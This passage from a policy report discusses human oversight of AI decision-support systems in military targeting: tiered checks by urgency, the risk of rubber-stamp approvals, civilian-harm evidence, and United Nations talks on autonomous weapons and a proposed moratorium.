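| Launcher in storage | Close to 0 | Yes |

The calculation counts all lives equally and leaves out launchers that escape. It still shows why a single rule for every strike would be a mistake, and why the need for speed in air defence does not justify rushing a strike on a warehouse.

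Checks can therefore vary with the stakes and the time available. The Senate's two tiers do this crudely, and CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance where, when and under what conditions staff may use a system. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that for the fastest decisions, human judgment may be more useful beforehand, when a commander sets geographical limits, confidence thresholds and the conditions for aborting. Final approval by someone who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to respond may be a formality. But limits set in the morning can be wrong by the afternoon if, for example, refugees start using a road in the area, so someone has to watch for changes that would make the limits invalid.

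If urgent strikes get faster checks, every strike may come to be treated as urgent. Urgency should depend on what the enemy is doing, such as preparing to fire, and not on the commander's own timetable. Human Rights Watch argues that, legally, a force that chooses a method that leaves too little time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. A headquarters could track the share of strikes that get the faster checks and ask for an explanation when it rises.

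Careful review may reduce effectiveness less than its critics assume. Crootof cites experts who found that as the rate of civilian harm in special operations missions fell, the rate of successful missions rose. This counts against the idea that protecting civilians always conflicts with military success, since a missile that mistakenly hits a school also misses its military target. It does not prove that protecting civilians makes missions more successful, because better intelligence could have caused both changes.

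### Discussions at the United Nations

No multilateral forum dealt specifically with AI decision-support systems when Blanchard and Bruun reviewed the field in 2025. They set out three options: adding these systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process, or taking no specific action. Participants in the existing talks have a decade of expertise on human control, but the mandate covers only autonomous weapons.

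States discussed military AI more broadly in Geneva in June 2026, in informal exchanges under General Assembly resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch called there for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place. A moratorium would prevent errors caused by the software, but it would also return staff to separate spreadsheets and slides, which have also caused errors. The armed forces that rely most on these systems have little reason to agree to it.

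The talks on autonomous weapons continued in September with a draft text that combines prohibitions and regulations. Human Rights Watch welcomed this structure in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Even if states adopt a treaty based on that text, a system that recommends a target to an officer would fall outside the talks' current mandate, however quickly the officer approves the target.
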